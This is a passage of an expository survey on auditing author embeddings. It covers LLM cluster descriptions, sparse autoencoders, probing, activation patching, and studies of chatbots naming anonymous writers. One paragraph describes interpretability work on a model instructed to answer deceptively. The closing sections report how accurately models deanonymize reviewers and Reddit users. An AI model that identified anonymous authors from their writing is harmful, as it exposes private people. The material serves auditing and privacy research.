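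Those may just have been the hardest texts, but the descriptions still didn't help anyone catch a mistake, which is what a forensic expert would most need from them. They did make people agree more, raising agreement from 0.03 to 0.45 on a measure where 0 is chance. A description that reflects how the model represents a text will tend to lead readers to the model's answer, which looks like better judgment whenever that answer is correct.

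### Letting the user pick the region

Fixed clusters may not include the region an investigator cares about. *IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user choose the region. It draws a two-dimensional map of the authors in a background collection, an unknown author and three suspects, and the user can zoom in on any part. The tool then gives GPT-4o texts by up to ten authors in that part, prompts it to describe the style they share, and separately counts grammatical features in the texts. It can also highlight every passage by the unknown author or a suspect that shows a given feature, so the user can check whether the text supports the description.

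Three graduate students judged whether the model had picked the right suspect, on five tasks with IXAM and five with fixed descriptions. Their average accuracy was 87% with both, a result Alshomary and colleagues call inconclusive. When the model was wrong, the students' average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 with the fixed descriptions and 3.2 with IXAM, but this evidence is not much stronger. Each confidence figure comes from just six judgments, and the students always used the fixed descriptions first and got a personal demonstration of IXAM before using it.

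The map can also mislead. Reducing hundreds of coordinates to two distorts distances, so authors who look like neighbours may not be. The team also began with 10,000 Reddit authors and removed everyone who didn't belong to a cluster, which left 2,252, so the map will look much more neatly clustered than the embedding is.

### What style words leave out

Both systems ask a language model about writing style, so the descriptions can leave out personal traits that the embedding also encodes. If a region contains mostly teenagers, the description may accurately list short sentences, slang and exclamation marks without mentioning that the region also tracks age. Similarly, a region of people who learned English late might be described as having "simple vocabulary" and a "direct tone". An auditor who reads only these descriptions could wrongly conclude that the embedding holds no personal information.

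The remedy is to compare regions with whatever labels exist for their authors. Suppose 10% of all authors are non-native speakers. We would expect a region of 60 authors to contain about 6 of them, so if it contains 24, the region is strongly related to native language, however it is described. Asking the language model what kind of people wrote the texts is a poor substitute because its answer may come from stereotypes, but the answer can suggest which labels to collect.

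Describing regions is most useful when the auditor has the texts of many background authors and wants to know what sort of writing the encoder places near a particular person's. It works less well for people whose embeddings fall between clusters, and it can't separate traits that occur together in the same region. Finding out whether the features in a description caused the encoder to group those authors requires tests on the encoder itself.

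### Features that nobody listed

A sparse autoencoder can give one person several features at once, and nobody has to list them in advance. It turns a vector x into a longer, mostly zero vector z, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Dz

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A, b and D are learned. Each column of D is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to one entry of z, and together these directions are called the dictionary. In the loss, the first term penalises information lost in the rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them.

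If an author's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the entries (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both rebuild the embedding exactly. The first set of entries sums to 1.4 and the second to 1. Training favors the second set because its sum is smaller, and that set describes the author with a single feature.

To name a feature, researchers give a language model some texts for which the feature's entry is high and others for which it is zero, and ask the model how the two sets differ.

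Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did this with the finished vectors of a search engine's text encoder, a situation much like being handed an author embedding. They trained on 8.8 million passages, with a dictionary 32 times as long as the vectors, and varied how many entries could be active. To check that features had a clear meaning, they gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked for the odd one out:

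| Active entries per passage | Variation lost in rebuilding | Search quality kept | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 80% | 86% |
| 64 | 15% | 84% | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 90% | 76% |

Fewer active entries make the features clearer but lose more of the vector. This is a problem for an audit, because a faint trace of an illness could lie entirely in the lost part, and no feature would then represent it. Running the same probe on x and on x̂ would reveal such a loss for any attribute with labels.

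People also used the feature names to pick which of ten passages a vector belonged to, and were right 94% of the time. But the other nine passages were random, so a name like "1960s prices" would usually be enough to identify the right one. Telling apart two authors who write about the same things would be much harder.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, build a new embedding instead of using an existing one. They feed each document to a large language model, apply a sparse autoencoder to the hidden state of every token, and keep each feature's highest value in the document. This gives a list of 65,536 entries, nearly all of them named. To compare two collections, they subtract how often each feature occurs in one from how often it occurs in the other. For instance, they compared the answers of ten chatbots and found that Grok-4 clarifies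 ambiguous questions more often than the other nine.

This method describes texts and can't by itself reveal what an author encoder has stored. But if the encoder separates two groups of authors, an auditor could use the method to list how their writing differs. Jiang and colleagues found it two to eight times cheaper than having a language model read everything and propose the differences.

### The nearest case to author embeddings

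Nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on author embeddings. The closest work is by Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, and concerns vectors learned from purchases and film ratings. They assume that a person is a mixture of a few modes of behaviour, such as 70% dog lover and 30% new parent. If the person's vector is an average over purchases, it should come out as roughly

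u ≈ 0.7·d₁ + 0.3·d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the average vectors of purchases typical of each mode. The same arithmetic would hold for an author embedding that averages a person's posts, so long as each post comes from one of a few modes. How few is an open question. In the autoencoders that Kozaczuk and colleagues used, a shopper had about 23 active features out of 512 on average, and a film viewer about 80 out of 1,024. Those numbers depend partly on settings the researchers chose, but a description of somebody in 80 parts is hard to call simple.

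To test the method against a known answer, the researchers invented 100,000 shoppers, each a mixture of two to six out of 75 modes, and had a language model write their purchase histories. They trained a network on these histories, and the autoencoder found 73 of the 75 directions in the network's vectors. It was less accurate at estimating how much of each mode a given shopper had. The cosine between the estimated and true mixtures averaged 0.58, while the best possible linear method would have reached 0.78. A list of themes in the population should therefore be more trustworthy than a profile of one person.

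They then let users search for real people with a phrase. A language model picked the features whose names matched the phrase, and the system ranked people by their values on those features. Among 5,027 American shoppers, searches for new parents and for people who had moved house had an average AUC of 0.72, measured against the shoppers' survey answers. Independent component analysis did equally well by this measure. On the film data, features from ordinary clustering ranked people about as well as the autoencoder's, but gave no score to 15% to 19% of the people who belonged in the results, compared with 2% for the autoencoder. Trying the simpler methods first seems sensible.

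Kozaczuk and colleagues also searched the film viewers for 14 demographic labels that had not been used in training or in naming the features. A baseline that compared the search phrase with the titles people had watched did hardly better than chance, and the autoencoder did significantly better. Its feature names describe tastes in films and, as with style words, can leave out a trait that the features help to predict.

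Sparse autoencoders may suit writing less well than shopping. *LISE* (2026), a paper on speaker embeddings, argues that thousands of on-or-off features fit voices badly because voices vary continuously, and it uses between 5 and 50 components instead. With writing, a sparse autoencoder would probably capture what people write about, such as whether they mention diabetes, better than gradual differences in how they write, such as average sentence length.

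### Why the features are hard to trust

The dictionary's size affects which features appear. In the example above, the author at (0.6, 0.8) may have two traits, one for each axis. A dictionary with two directions would list both, but the larger dictionary replaces them with a single feature for the combination, because that lowers the penalty. One trait can also split across several features. Among the invented shoppers, a typical feature correlated at only about 0.35 with the mode it matched best, and merging features with similar directions raised this to about 0.70 in the largest vectors tested. We therefore can't count traits by counting features. The overlap between small and large dictionaries described earlier is more encouraging, but far from complete.

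A larger dictionary can also have less reliable features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten more of the same kind, and measured the share of new texts that also activated the feature. This share, called the feature's sensitivity, fell on average as dictionaries grew in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. One known cause is that a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay at zero on a text about algebra because algebra has its own feature.

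Even some well-named features were unreliable. Of 1,347 features whose names scored at least 0.9 for accuracy, 82 (6%) missed at least half of the new texts, and 23 missed at least four fifths. Human judges found 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the quality of the texts doesn't explain the misses. The 6% may not hold for rare features or those that depend on a long context, which the test left out. In an audit, a high value on "mentions of cancer treatment" is informative, but a zero doesn't show that the vector lacks this information. The feature may miss many people it ought to include, even if its name fits every text that activates it.

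Testing many features also produces false positives. If an auditor compares 1,000 features between two groups that don't differ, about 50 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with "knockoffs", artificial copies that reproduce the correlations among the real features but have no connection to the labels. A real feature counts as a discovery only if a classifier gives it clearly more weight than its copy, with the threshold set so that about 10% of discoveries are expected to be false. Of the 512 most active features in a small language model, 129 passed this test when the classifier was separating positive film reviews from negative ones.

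Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature for French words can fail to predict whether somebody liked a film without being noise, and failing a strict test doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. The study also covers only one model and one task. The procedure would work well in an audit, where the labels might be people's age groups instead of whether they liked a film.

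It is also unclear whether training the autoencoder's dictionary matters. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with random, frozen dictionaries matched fully trained ones. In their own comparison, a version that kept its directions close to a random start did as well only when the dictionary was many times longer than the vectors. An auditor can run the same control, and should be suspicious if names for features from a random dictionary look as convincing as names for features from a trained one.

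### Finding hypotheses and testing them

A sparse autoencoder is usually the wrong tool for an attribute the auditor can already name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's own vectors. This is expected, because the features are computed from the vectors and can only lose information. Results like this led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

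Peng and colleagues reply that in such tests the researcher chooses the concept in advance and gives it to the method. They think autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts, for example when someone wants to know what predicts whether readers click on a headline but has no hypotheses yet. A logistic regression on the original vectors may predict the clicks better, but it won't produce a list of candidate reasons in plain language.

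This seems right for author embeddings too, and it suggests a way to use the tools together. Before looking at any features, the auditor splits the authors into two halves. The auditor uses the first half to train the autoencoder, name its features and write down a few specific claims, such as that one feature is high for people who learned English as adults. The auditor then tests only those claims on labelled people in the second half, alongside a probe on the original vectors. If there are ten claims and all are wrong, a test at the 5% level will pass 0.5 of them on average, compared with 50 if the auditor tested 1,000 features that had no real effect.

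## Checking whether the model uses what was found

A probe can show that an attribute can be decoded from a vector, and a description can fit the texts around that vector, but neither shows why an encoder matched two texts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers built up a large catalogue of probe results between 2016 and 2019. They caution that drawing conclusions from these results still requires care. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes.

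### Decodable but hardly used

Finished author embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, and a probe can detect an attribute that barely affects that similarity. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and along some direction every writer over 40 scores 0.05 and every younger writer scores −0.05. A probe can multiply this score by a large weight and get everybody's age group right. Cosine similarity applies no such weight, so this direction adds only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the similarity of two older writers, and subtracts 0.0025 from the similarity of an older and a younger one. If the other directions change similarities by 0.1 or more, age will almost never decide who ranks first.

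Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap inside a language model. They studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in a model told to answer "true" or "false" deceptively. They split the model's hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference was smaller. Removing the shared features changed 12% of the answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features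 had some effect.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that the middle-layer vectors for the objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a conversation partner's expertise was most decodable in a language model's early layers, but changing it there had almost no effect on later layers. The same change past the midpoint carried through almost completely, though probes there were near chance. That experiment used one model and artificial dialogues, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a failed probe that a model doesn't use the information.

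### Removing an attribute or editing the text

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes a property from the vectors and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. If w is a direction of length 1 that predicts native language, the edited author embedding is

u′ = u − (w·u)w

For an author at (0.6, 0.8) and a direction (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks, which for an author encoder would be:

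1. A probe can predict native language from the original vectors.
2. The encoder identifies authors less often after the removal.
3. The loss is larger than after removing the same number of random directions.
4. Adding the true label back restores most of the loss.

The fourth check helps detect whether the edit removed too much. If people who learned English late often write about visas, the direction may also encode that topic, and removing it could lower performance even if the encoder ignored their English. Supplying the label would then restore little of the lost performance. The edit may also remove too little, so it's worth training a new probe on the edited vectors. If the new probe still predicts native language, an unchanged ranking doesn't show that native language was unused.

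Anyone who can run the encoder can test a description of a match by editing the texts. Alshomary and colleagues suggest this for their own descriptions of writing style, which they concede may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without identifying what the model actually used. If a description attributes a match to exclamation marks, an auditor can replace them with full stops and compute the similarity again. A drop from 0.82 to 0.81 would mean that the exclamation marks contributed little, at least while the other cues were present.

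Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, ran an automated version of this on computer programs. They trained language models to name a program's author and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed. They then deleted the highest-scoring tokens, or kept only those, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. If deletion lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, their necessity measure is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Deleting the top 30% of tokens made most models much less certain, while keeping only those tokens left them fairly confident. But a program missing nearly a third of its tokens is unlike anything in the training data, so the test needs a control that deletes as many tokens at random. Different models also relied on different tokens for the same author, so an explanation established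 for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes the model's internal state without changing the text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its hidden states, then run it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing some of its states with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced states carried information about the landmark.

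For authorship the test needs an anchor text, another text by the same author and a text by somebody else:

1. Run the right author's text, save the hidden states at every layer, and compute the similarity to the anchor, say 0.80.
2. Run the wrong author's text and do the same, which gives, say, 0.60.
3. Run the wrong author's text again, but overwrite the hidden states at one layer with the right author's and let the remaining layers continue from there.
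4. Compute the new similarity, then repeat with another layer.

If the patched text scores 0.75, the patch has recovered (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60) = 75% of the difference. This percentage becomes unstable when the two original scores are close. If they are 0.80 and 0.79, a change of 0.02 counts as 200%. Researchers therefore sometimes record only whether the ranking is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such yes-or-no measures hide contributions that don't cross the threshold and exaggerate the one that does, so they advise comparing several measures.

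The direction of copying also matters. Copying the right author's states into the wrong author's run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the match, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose an encoder can recognise somebody by either their odd spelling or their double spaces. Restoring one of these is then enough to restore the match, and destroying only one doesn't break it. If the match requires both, restoring only one has no effect, but destroying either one breaks the match.

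A patch can only trace the difference between the two texts. Texts by different people usually differ in subject and mood as well as style, so a successful patch doesn't show which of these the restored states contain. To trace regional spelling, for example, one would use two copies of the same text, one with "colour" and one with "color".

How much of the layer the patch covers also matters. In an ordinary encoder, each layer works only on the states from the previous layer. If we overwrite every token's state, all later layers compute what they would have computed for the right author's text, and the match returns whichever layer we choose. A patch therefore has to leave part of the state unchanged to locate anything. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024), which applies patching to a search model's ranking score,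 lists smaller targets, such as the output of a single attention head.

### The same network with different scoring

Kulumba and colleagues used probes and patching to explain the gap, mentioned earlier, between encoders that average their token vectors and encoders that compare passages token by token. Their three trained encoders all start from ModernBERT, a network with 149 million parameters, and differ only in how they score passages. In this study, an "author" is a team of co-authors. Matching passages come from different academic papers, and non-matching passages come from the same field, so topic should help little in telling them apart.

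The averaging encoder takes the cosine between two mean vectors. The token-level score is

s(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, pⱼ)

For each token i of the anchor, it finds the most similar token j in the other passage, and then adds up these similarities. A third encoder does the same with averages of two neighbouring tokens. Recall@20 is the share of right passages that appear in the top 20:

| Encoder | Recall@20 | Recall@100 |
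|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.121 | 0.294 |
| Token by token | 0.485 | 0.678 |
| Two tokens at a time | 0.497 | 0.700 |
| E5, a search model without authorship training | 0.167 | 0.269 |

Kulumba and colleagues then trained probes at every layer to predict nine groups of style features, including word length, punctuation and function words. The results were almost the same for all four models. At the best layer, the probes explained between 57.5% and 58.0% of the variation in average word length, and 49.6% of the variation in the frequency of "the" in every model. Yet one model finds four times as many right passages as another, a difference that these probe results don't reveal.

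Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the encoders contain similar style information but differ in how their scoring uses it. The probes don't quite establish this, because they read the average of a layer's token states even in the encoders that compare tokens. If the advantage of those encoders lies in individual tokens, averaging may have removed it before the probe was fitted. The researchers limit the finding to the features they tested and don't claim that the full hidden states are equivalent.

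### Why averaging might lose the author

Averaging can discard differences that a token-level score captures. Suppose the anchor has two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). One passage has tokens at the same two points, and another has both tokens at (0.71, 0.71). The averages of all three texts point the same way, so both passages have a cosine of 1 with the anchor. The token-level score is 2 for the first passage and about 1.4 for the second.

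Kulumba and colleagues also argue that with token-level scoring, training can concentrate on the tokens that distinguish authors. Training adjusts each token's vector according to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that vector. When the score depends only on an average over m tokens, every token gets the same gradient, scaled by 1/m. In a passage of 130 tokens, a token in an unusual phrase gets the same 1/130 share as a comma. With token-level scoring, they argue, only tokens chosen as a best match get a gradient.

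However, their derivation swaps the roles of the two passages. In the scoring formula above, every anchor token has a best match and so receives a training signal, and only tokens in the other passage can go without one. Token-level training is still more selective than averaging, but less so than they describe.

They predict from this that the averaging encoder must gather its authorship information early, in a form that survives the average, while the others can keep refining single tokens until the late layers. This explains why the gathering has to happen before the final average, but not why it should happen at layer 10 rather than layer 20.

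The patching results agree with the prediction. Kulumba and colleagues define the consolidation point as the first layer at which patching gives the right ranking in more than 75% of cases. This point was layer 10 for the averaging encoder, layer 16 for token-level scoring and layer 15 for two tokens at a time. They also patched checkpoints saved during training and found that, in the averaging encoder, the layer where recovery begins moved from layer 15 after 3,000 steps to layer 9 at the end.

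### How far to trust the layer numbers

The patching used 148 triplets of an anchor, a right passage and a wrong one, all drawn from the ten most frequent author teams with enough documents. In 50 of them the wrong team has no member in common with the right one, in another 50 it shares at least one, and in the remaining 48 the right passage comes from a different field than the anchor. Only triplets that an encoder ranked correctly without patching could be used for it:

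| Encoder | No shared author | Shared author | Different field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 45 | 28 | 42 |
| Token by token | 49 | 32 | 46 |
| Two tokens at a time | 49 | 33 | 46 |

With 28 triplets, a recovery rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, or more if triplets from the same team behave alike. The gap of about six layers appears in all three groups, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The sample is too small to distinguish layer 15 from layer 16, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only one starting network, so the exact layers may differ in another.

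A more serious problem is that the written procedure can't produce the reported curves. It replaces the wrong passage's hidden states at a layer with the right passage's, which should restore the ranking at every layer, for the reason given above. Yet the reported recovery is near or below chance in many early and middle layers, so the patch they ran must have differed from the description, perhaps by covering only part of the state. Their formula for the ranking also compares two patched scores, while the procedure defines only one. Finally, copying the right author's states into the wrong author's run tests whether authorship information is sufficient, although they describe the result as showing where it becomes necessary.

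The layer numbers are therefore provisional until someone repeats the experiment with a fully specified patch. The difference in recall doesn't depend on the patching, and neither does the finding that similar probe results can accompany very different performance.

### Coordinates with names from the start

A designer can build the vector from readable features instead of trying to explain a neural encoder afterwards. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) counts 680 features of a text in nine groups, including letters, punctuation marks, function words, pairs of neighbouring parts of speech and constructions such as the passive. It divides each count by the total for its group and converts the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a background collection. If "when" makes up 2% of the function words in a text, and the background average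 is 1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the z-score is 2.5.

The similarity of two texts is the cosine of their z-scores, so each feature's contribution can be calculated directly. If the z-scores for "when" are 2.5 and 2, that feature adds 5 to the sum of products. A list of the largest products faithfully explains the score because the score is calculated entirely from the features' z-scores.

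In short texts, a few words can produce extreme values. One author of text messages had a z-score of 6.72 for using a word like "but" followed by a subordinating conjunction, because of just two messages. Another scored 1.61 for superlatives because of the word "wickedest", which Zeng and colleagues think probably reflects the collection's British origin. So a coordinate with a purely grammatical name can still carry personal information.

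Gram2Vec is more readable than LUAR but less accurate. On texts from several genres, it had an equal error rate of 27.6%, compared with 15.5% for LUAR. A weighted combination of the two reached 15.1%, but this improvement is too small to establish whether Gram2Vec adds anything that LUAR misses.

*Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs* (Patel, Rao and colleagues, 2023) introduced LISA, a vector of 768 numbers, each meant to be the probability that a particular sentence, such as "The author is using an emoji", applies to a text. Patel and colleagues had GPT-3 describe 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts and rewrite the descriptions as short sentences, which produced about 1.26 million distinct sentences. They trained a smaller network to predict whether a sentence fits a text, selected 768 sentences, and trained another network to output all 768 scores at once.

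The names are easy to read, but the scores often don't match them. Across 55 comparisons with human judgments or other existing labels, the average correlation was 0.34. It was 0.79 for positive and negative Yelp reviews, but 0.17 for "The author is female" and 0.005 for "The author is a Democrat". When Patel and colleagues inspected 2,000 high scores by hand, 10% were fundamental errors, such as naming the opposite of what the text showed, and another 6% came from misleading associations. One post that ended in "WOOOOOOOOOOOO" and contained no exclamation marks scored 1.00 for using two of them.

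A vector can follow content even when nearly all its coordinates are named for features of style. On STEL-or-Content, which tests style against meaning, the plain LISA vector matched texts by style only 3% of the time, compared with 25% for the encoder of Wegmann and colleagues. LISA's scores come from a neural network, so listing the highest coordinates doesn't explain why the network gave those scores. Anyone can check Gram2Vec's scores by counting features in the text, although the software that parses the grammar can make mistakes.

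### A neural correction to a readable score

*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* combines the two kinds of system. Gram2Vec first gives a pair of texts a readable similarity s between −1 and 1. A neural network then predicts a correction r, and the final score is s + r. In training, the target for the correction is

r = y − s

where y is 1 if the texts share an author and −1 if they don't. For a same-author pair with a readable similarity of 0.2, the network should therefore learn to answer 0.8.

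The team tested this on 10,000 pairs from each of four sources, half of them by the same author. With LUAR as the neural network, the AUCs were:

| Texts | Gram2Vec alone | LUAR alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu, a Russian site | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combined system recovers most of LUAR's advantage, though it scores four points below LUAR on Reddit. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much of the final score the readable part explains. Alshomary and colleagues point out that the correction comes with no explanation.

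### What "interpretability confidence" measures

To quantify the readable part, the team define an interpretability confidence. If the system decides that two texts share an author, it is

(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|)

and if it decides that they don't, 1 − s replaces 1 + s. With a readable similarity of 0.2 and a correction of 0.5, the ratio is 1.2/1.7 = 0.71. The average on Reddit was 0.65, which the team take as a sign that the system remains usefully interpretable.

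The name "interpretability confidence" is misleading, because the ratio can be high even when the correction reverses the readable part's answer. In their worked examples, the team call two texts a match if the final score exceeds 0.5. A readable similarity of 0.2 is below that, so Gram2Vec alone would have classified the texts as written by different people. The correction raised the score to 0.7 and reversed that result, yet the readable part's share under the ratio is 71%. The correction also reversed the answer in one of the team's own examples, where the readable similarity is 0.20, the correction is 0.82 and the interpretability confidence is 0.59, which the team call moderately high.

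This happens because the formula measures the readable score from −1, the bottom of the scale, so a similarity of 0 counts as a contribution of 1. A readable system that returned 0 for every pair would carry no information, but with corrections of 0.6 in either direction, its interpretability confidence would be 1/1.6 = 0.63, close to the reported average. The confidence is also above zero when the readable features point the wrong way. If the readable similarity is −0.4 and a correction of 1.0 turns the pair into a match, the confidence is 0.6/1.6 = 0.38.

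The training target weakens the link further. The team expect the correction to be small when the readable system is right, but a different-author pair with a readable similarity of 0.1 has a target correction of −1.1 even though it is already on the correct side of the threshold. Two same-author pairs with readable similarities of 0.2 and −0.3 have target corrections of 0.8 and 1.3, so a perfect network would give both a final score of 1. The network would have cancelled out the readable score, but the readable score's contribution, as measured by the ratio, would still be 60% and 35%.

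It would be more informative to report the readable system's prediction without the correction, whether the correction reversed it, and how often each is right on similar pairs. An auditor can also test whether a feature contributes to the final score by editing the texts. Suppose rewriting the passive sentences in one text lowers the readable similarity from 0.20 to 0.10. If the correction stays at 0.50, the final score also falls by 0.10, so the passives contributed to it. If the correction rises to 0.60, the final score doesn't change, so the passives weren't a reason for the match, even if they ranked high on the list of shared features.

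## What a language model infers about the person writing to it

The weights of a general-purpose language model can retain a good deal about people whose writing was in the training data. The hidden states it computes during a conversation can also carry information about someone whose writing was not, even though the model has no table with a row for each user. The simplest way to find out what a model has inferred is to ask it. Its answers can be surprisingly accurate, or wrong but stated with confidence, and they may leave out assumptions that still affect its responses to the user.

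### Naming the author of an unpublished text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave three chatbots 125 words from an unpublished draft about a foreign television series and asked who wrote it. As Piper recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude gave the same answer on a friend's computer, so it wasn't reading Piper's account details. It also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay written 15 years earlier.

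Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. It attributed some of their messages to other members of the same circle, including Piper, perhaps because friends pick up each other's habits. These errors also make its correct answers harder to judge. Piper doesn't say how often Claude would name her as the author of essays by strangers, so we can't tell how much of its success came from how often it tended to guess her name.

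*Frontier models need only one text* describes a much larger test, with 18,677 texts that were either private or newer than nearly all the models tested. Most of the texts were reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which. Each model received one text at a time and had to name the author without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

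| Model | Named the right reviewer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

These figures cover 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. Fable 5.2 also identified a co-author of 46% of new papers in computational linguistics and the username of the person who wrote 31% of new Reddit comments. An author encoder needs a text by a known author to compare with the anonymous one, whereas these models relied on what they had retained from training.

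The reviews were easier to attribute than random text from the internet, because a review shows its author's specialism and only a few thousand people reviewed for the conference. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

The models used both wording and content. After an automatic paraphraser rewrote a smaller set of private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. Paraphrasing papers lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's subject and references survive paraphrasing.

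### Why well-known writers are easier to name

Fable 5.2's accuracy depended heavily on how much the writer had published or posted:

| Texts | Writer | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | not active in that community in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 1 to 50 posts there in the past year | 13% |
| Reddit comments | more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction | no profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |
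| Fiction | 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Fiction | more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The researchers also gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's familiarity rating was a better predictor of whether it would identify the account than the account's activity was, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.78.

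A model's weights may therefore hold something close to an embedding row for a writer it is familiar with, though not for other writers. In a further experiment that supports this, Opus 5.5 wrote two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, knowing only the username and the community, and then tried to name the person imitated in each comment. It recognised the intended person in at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it rated familiar and had also identified from real comments. It recognised nobody among the accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor identified. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so the imitations might not fool a human reader, but the username evidently gave it some information about how the person writes.

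If a model fails to name somebody, that is only weak evidence that it has retained nothing about them. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was more informative. It gave a confidence of at least 25% on a quarter of the texts, and it was right on 87% of those, so about 3% of all texts got a wrong name with that much confidence. But the 87% depends on how many of the test's writers the model already knows. When it has never encountered the writer, any name it gives is wrong, so a confident answer is much weaker evidence when the likely author is an ordinary employee than when it is a famous columnist.

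The reasons models give deserve less trust than the names they guess. Piper found many of the reasons nonsensical. Claude, for instance, justified one correct answer by saying that effective altruists famously love the film under review, a claim Piper doubts. In the larger study, a search-assisted model judged 95.9% of 5,414 checkable claims in the explanations to be true. That doesn't contradict Piper's main point, because a true statement about a reviewer's earlier work may have played no part in the identification.

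### Mistaking formality for age

Models can also guess the traits of unfamiliar writers. Lee (2026) tested this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* with three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey season tickets.

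Six models matched the answers to the writers' ages and genders. In a separate test, the models estimated the ages without being given the options. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly | Estimated that writer's age correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% |
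| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. The three weakest models usually assigned the formal answer to the 28-year-old, and across all three texts they reported an average confidence between 73% and 88%. Even Claude Fable 5 seems to have matched the texts correctly mainly by comparing the options, since it rarely guessed the right age without them. Its accuracy across all three texts also fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said they came from a community-college biology exam.

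After learning the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But it had been the least accurate and the most confident, so a model's judgments aren't more reliable just because it can describe its own bias fluently.

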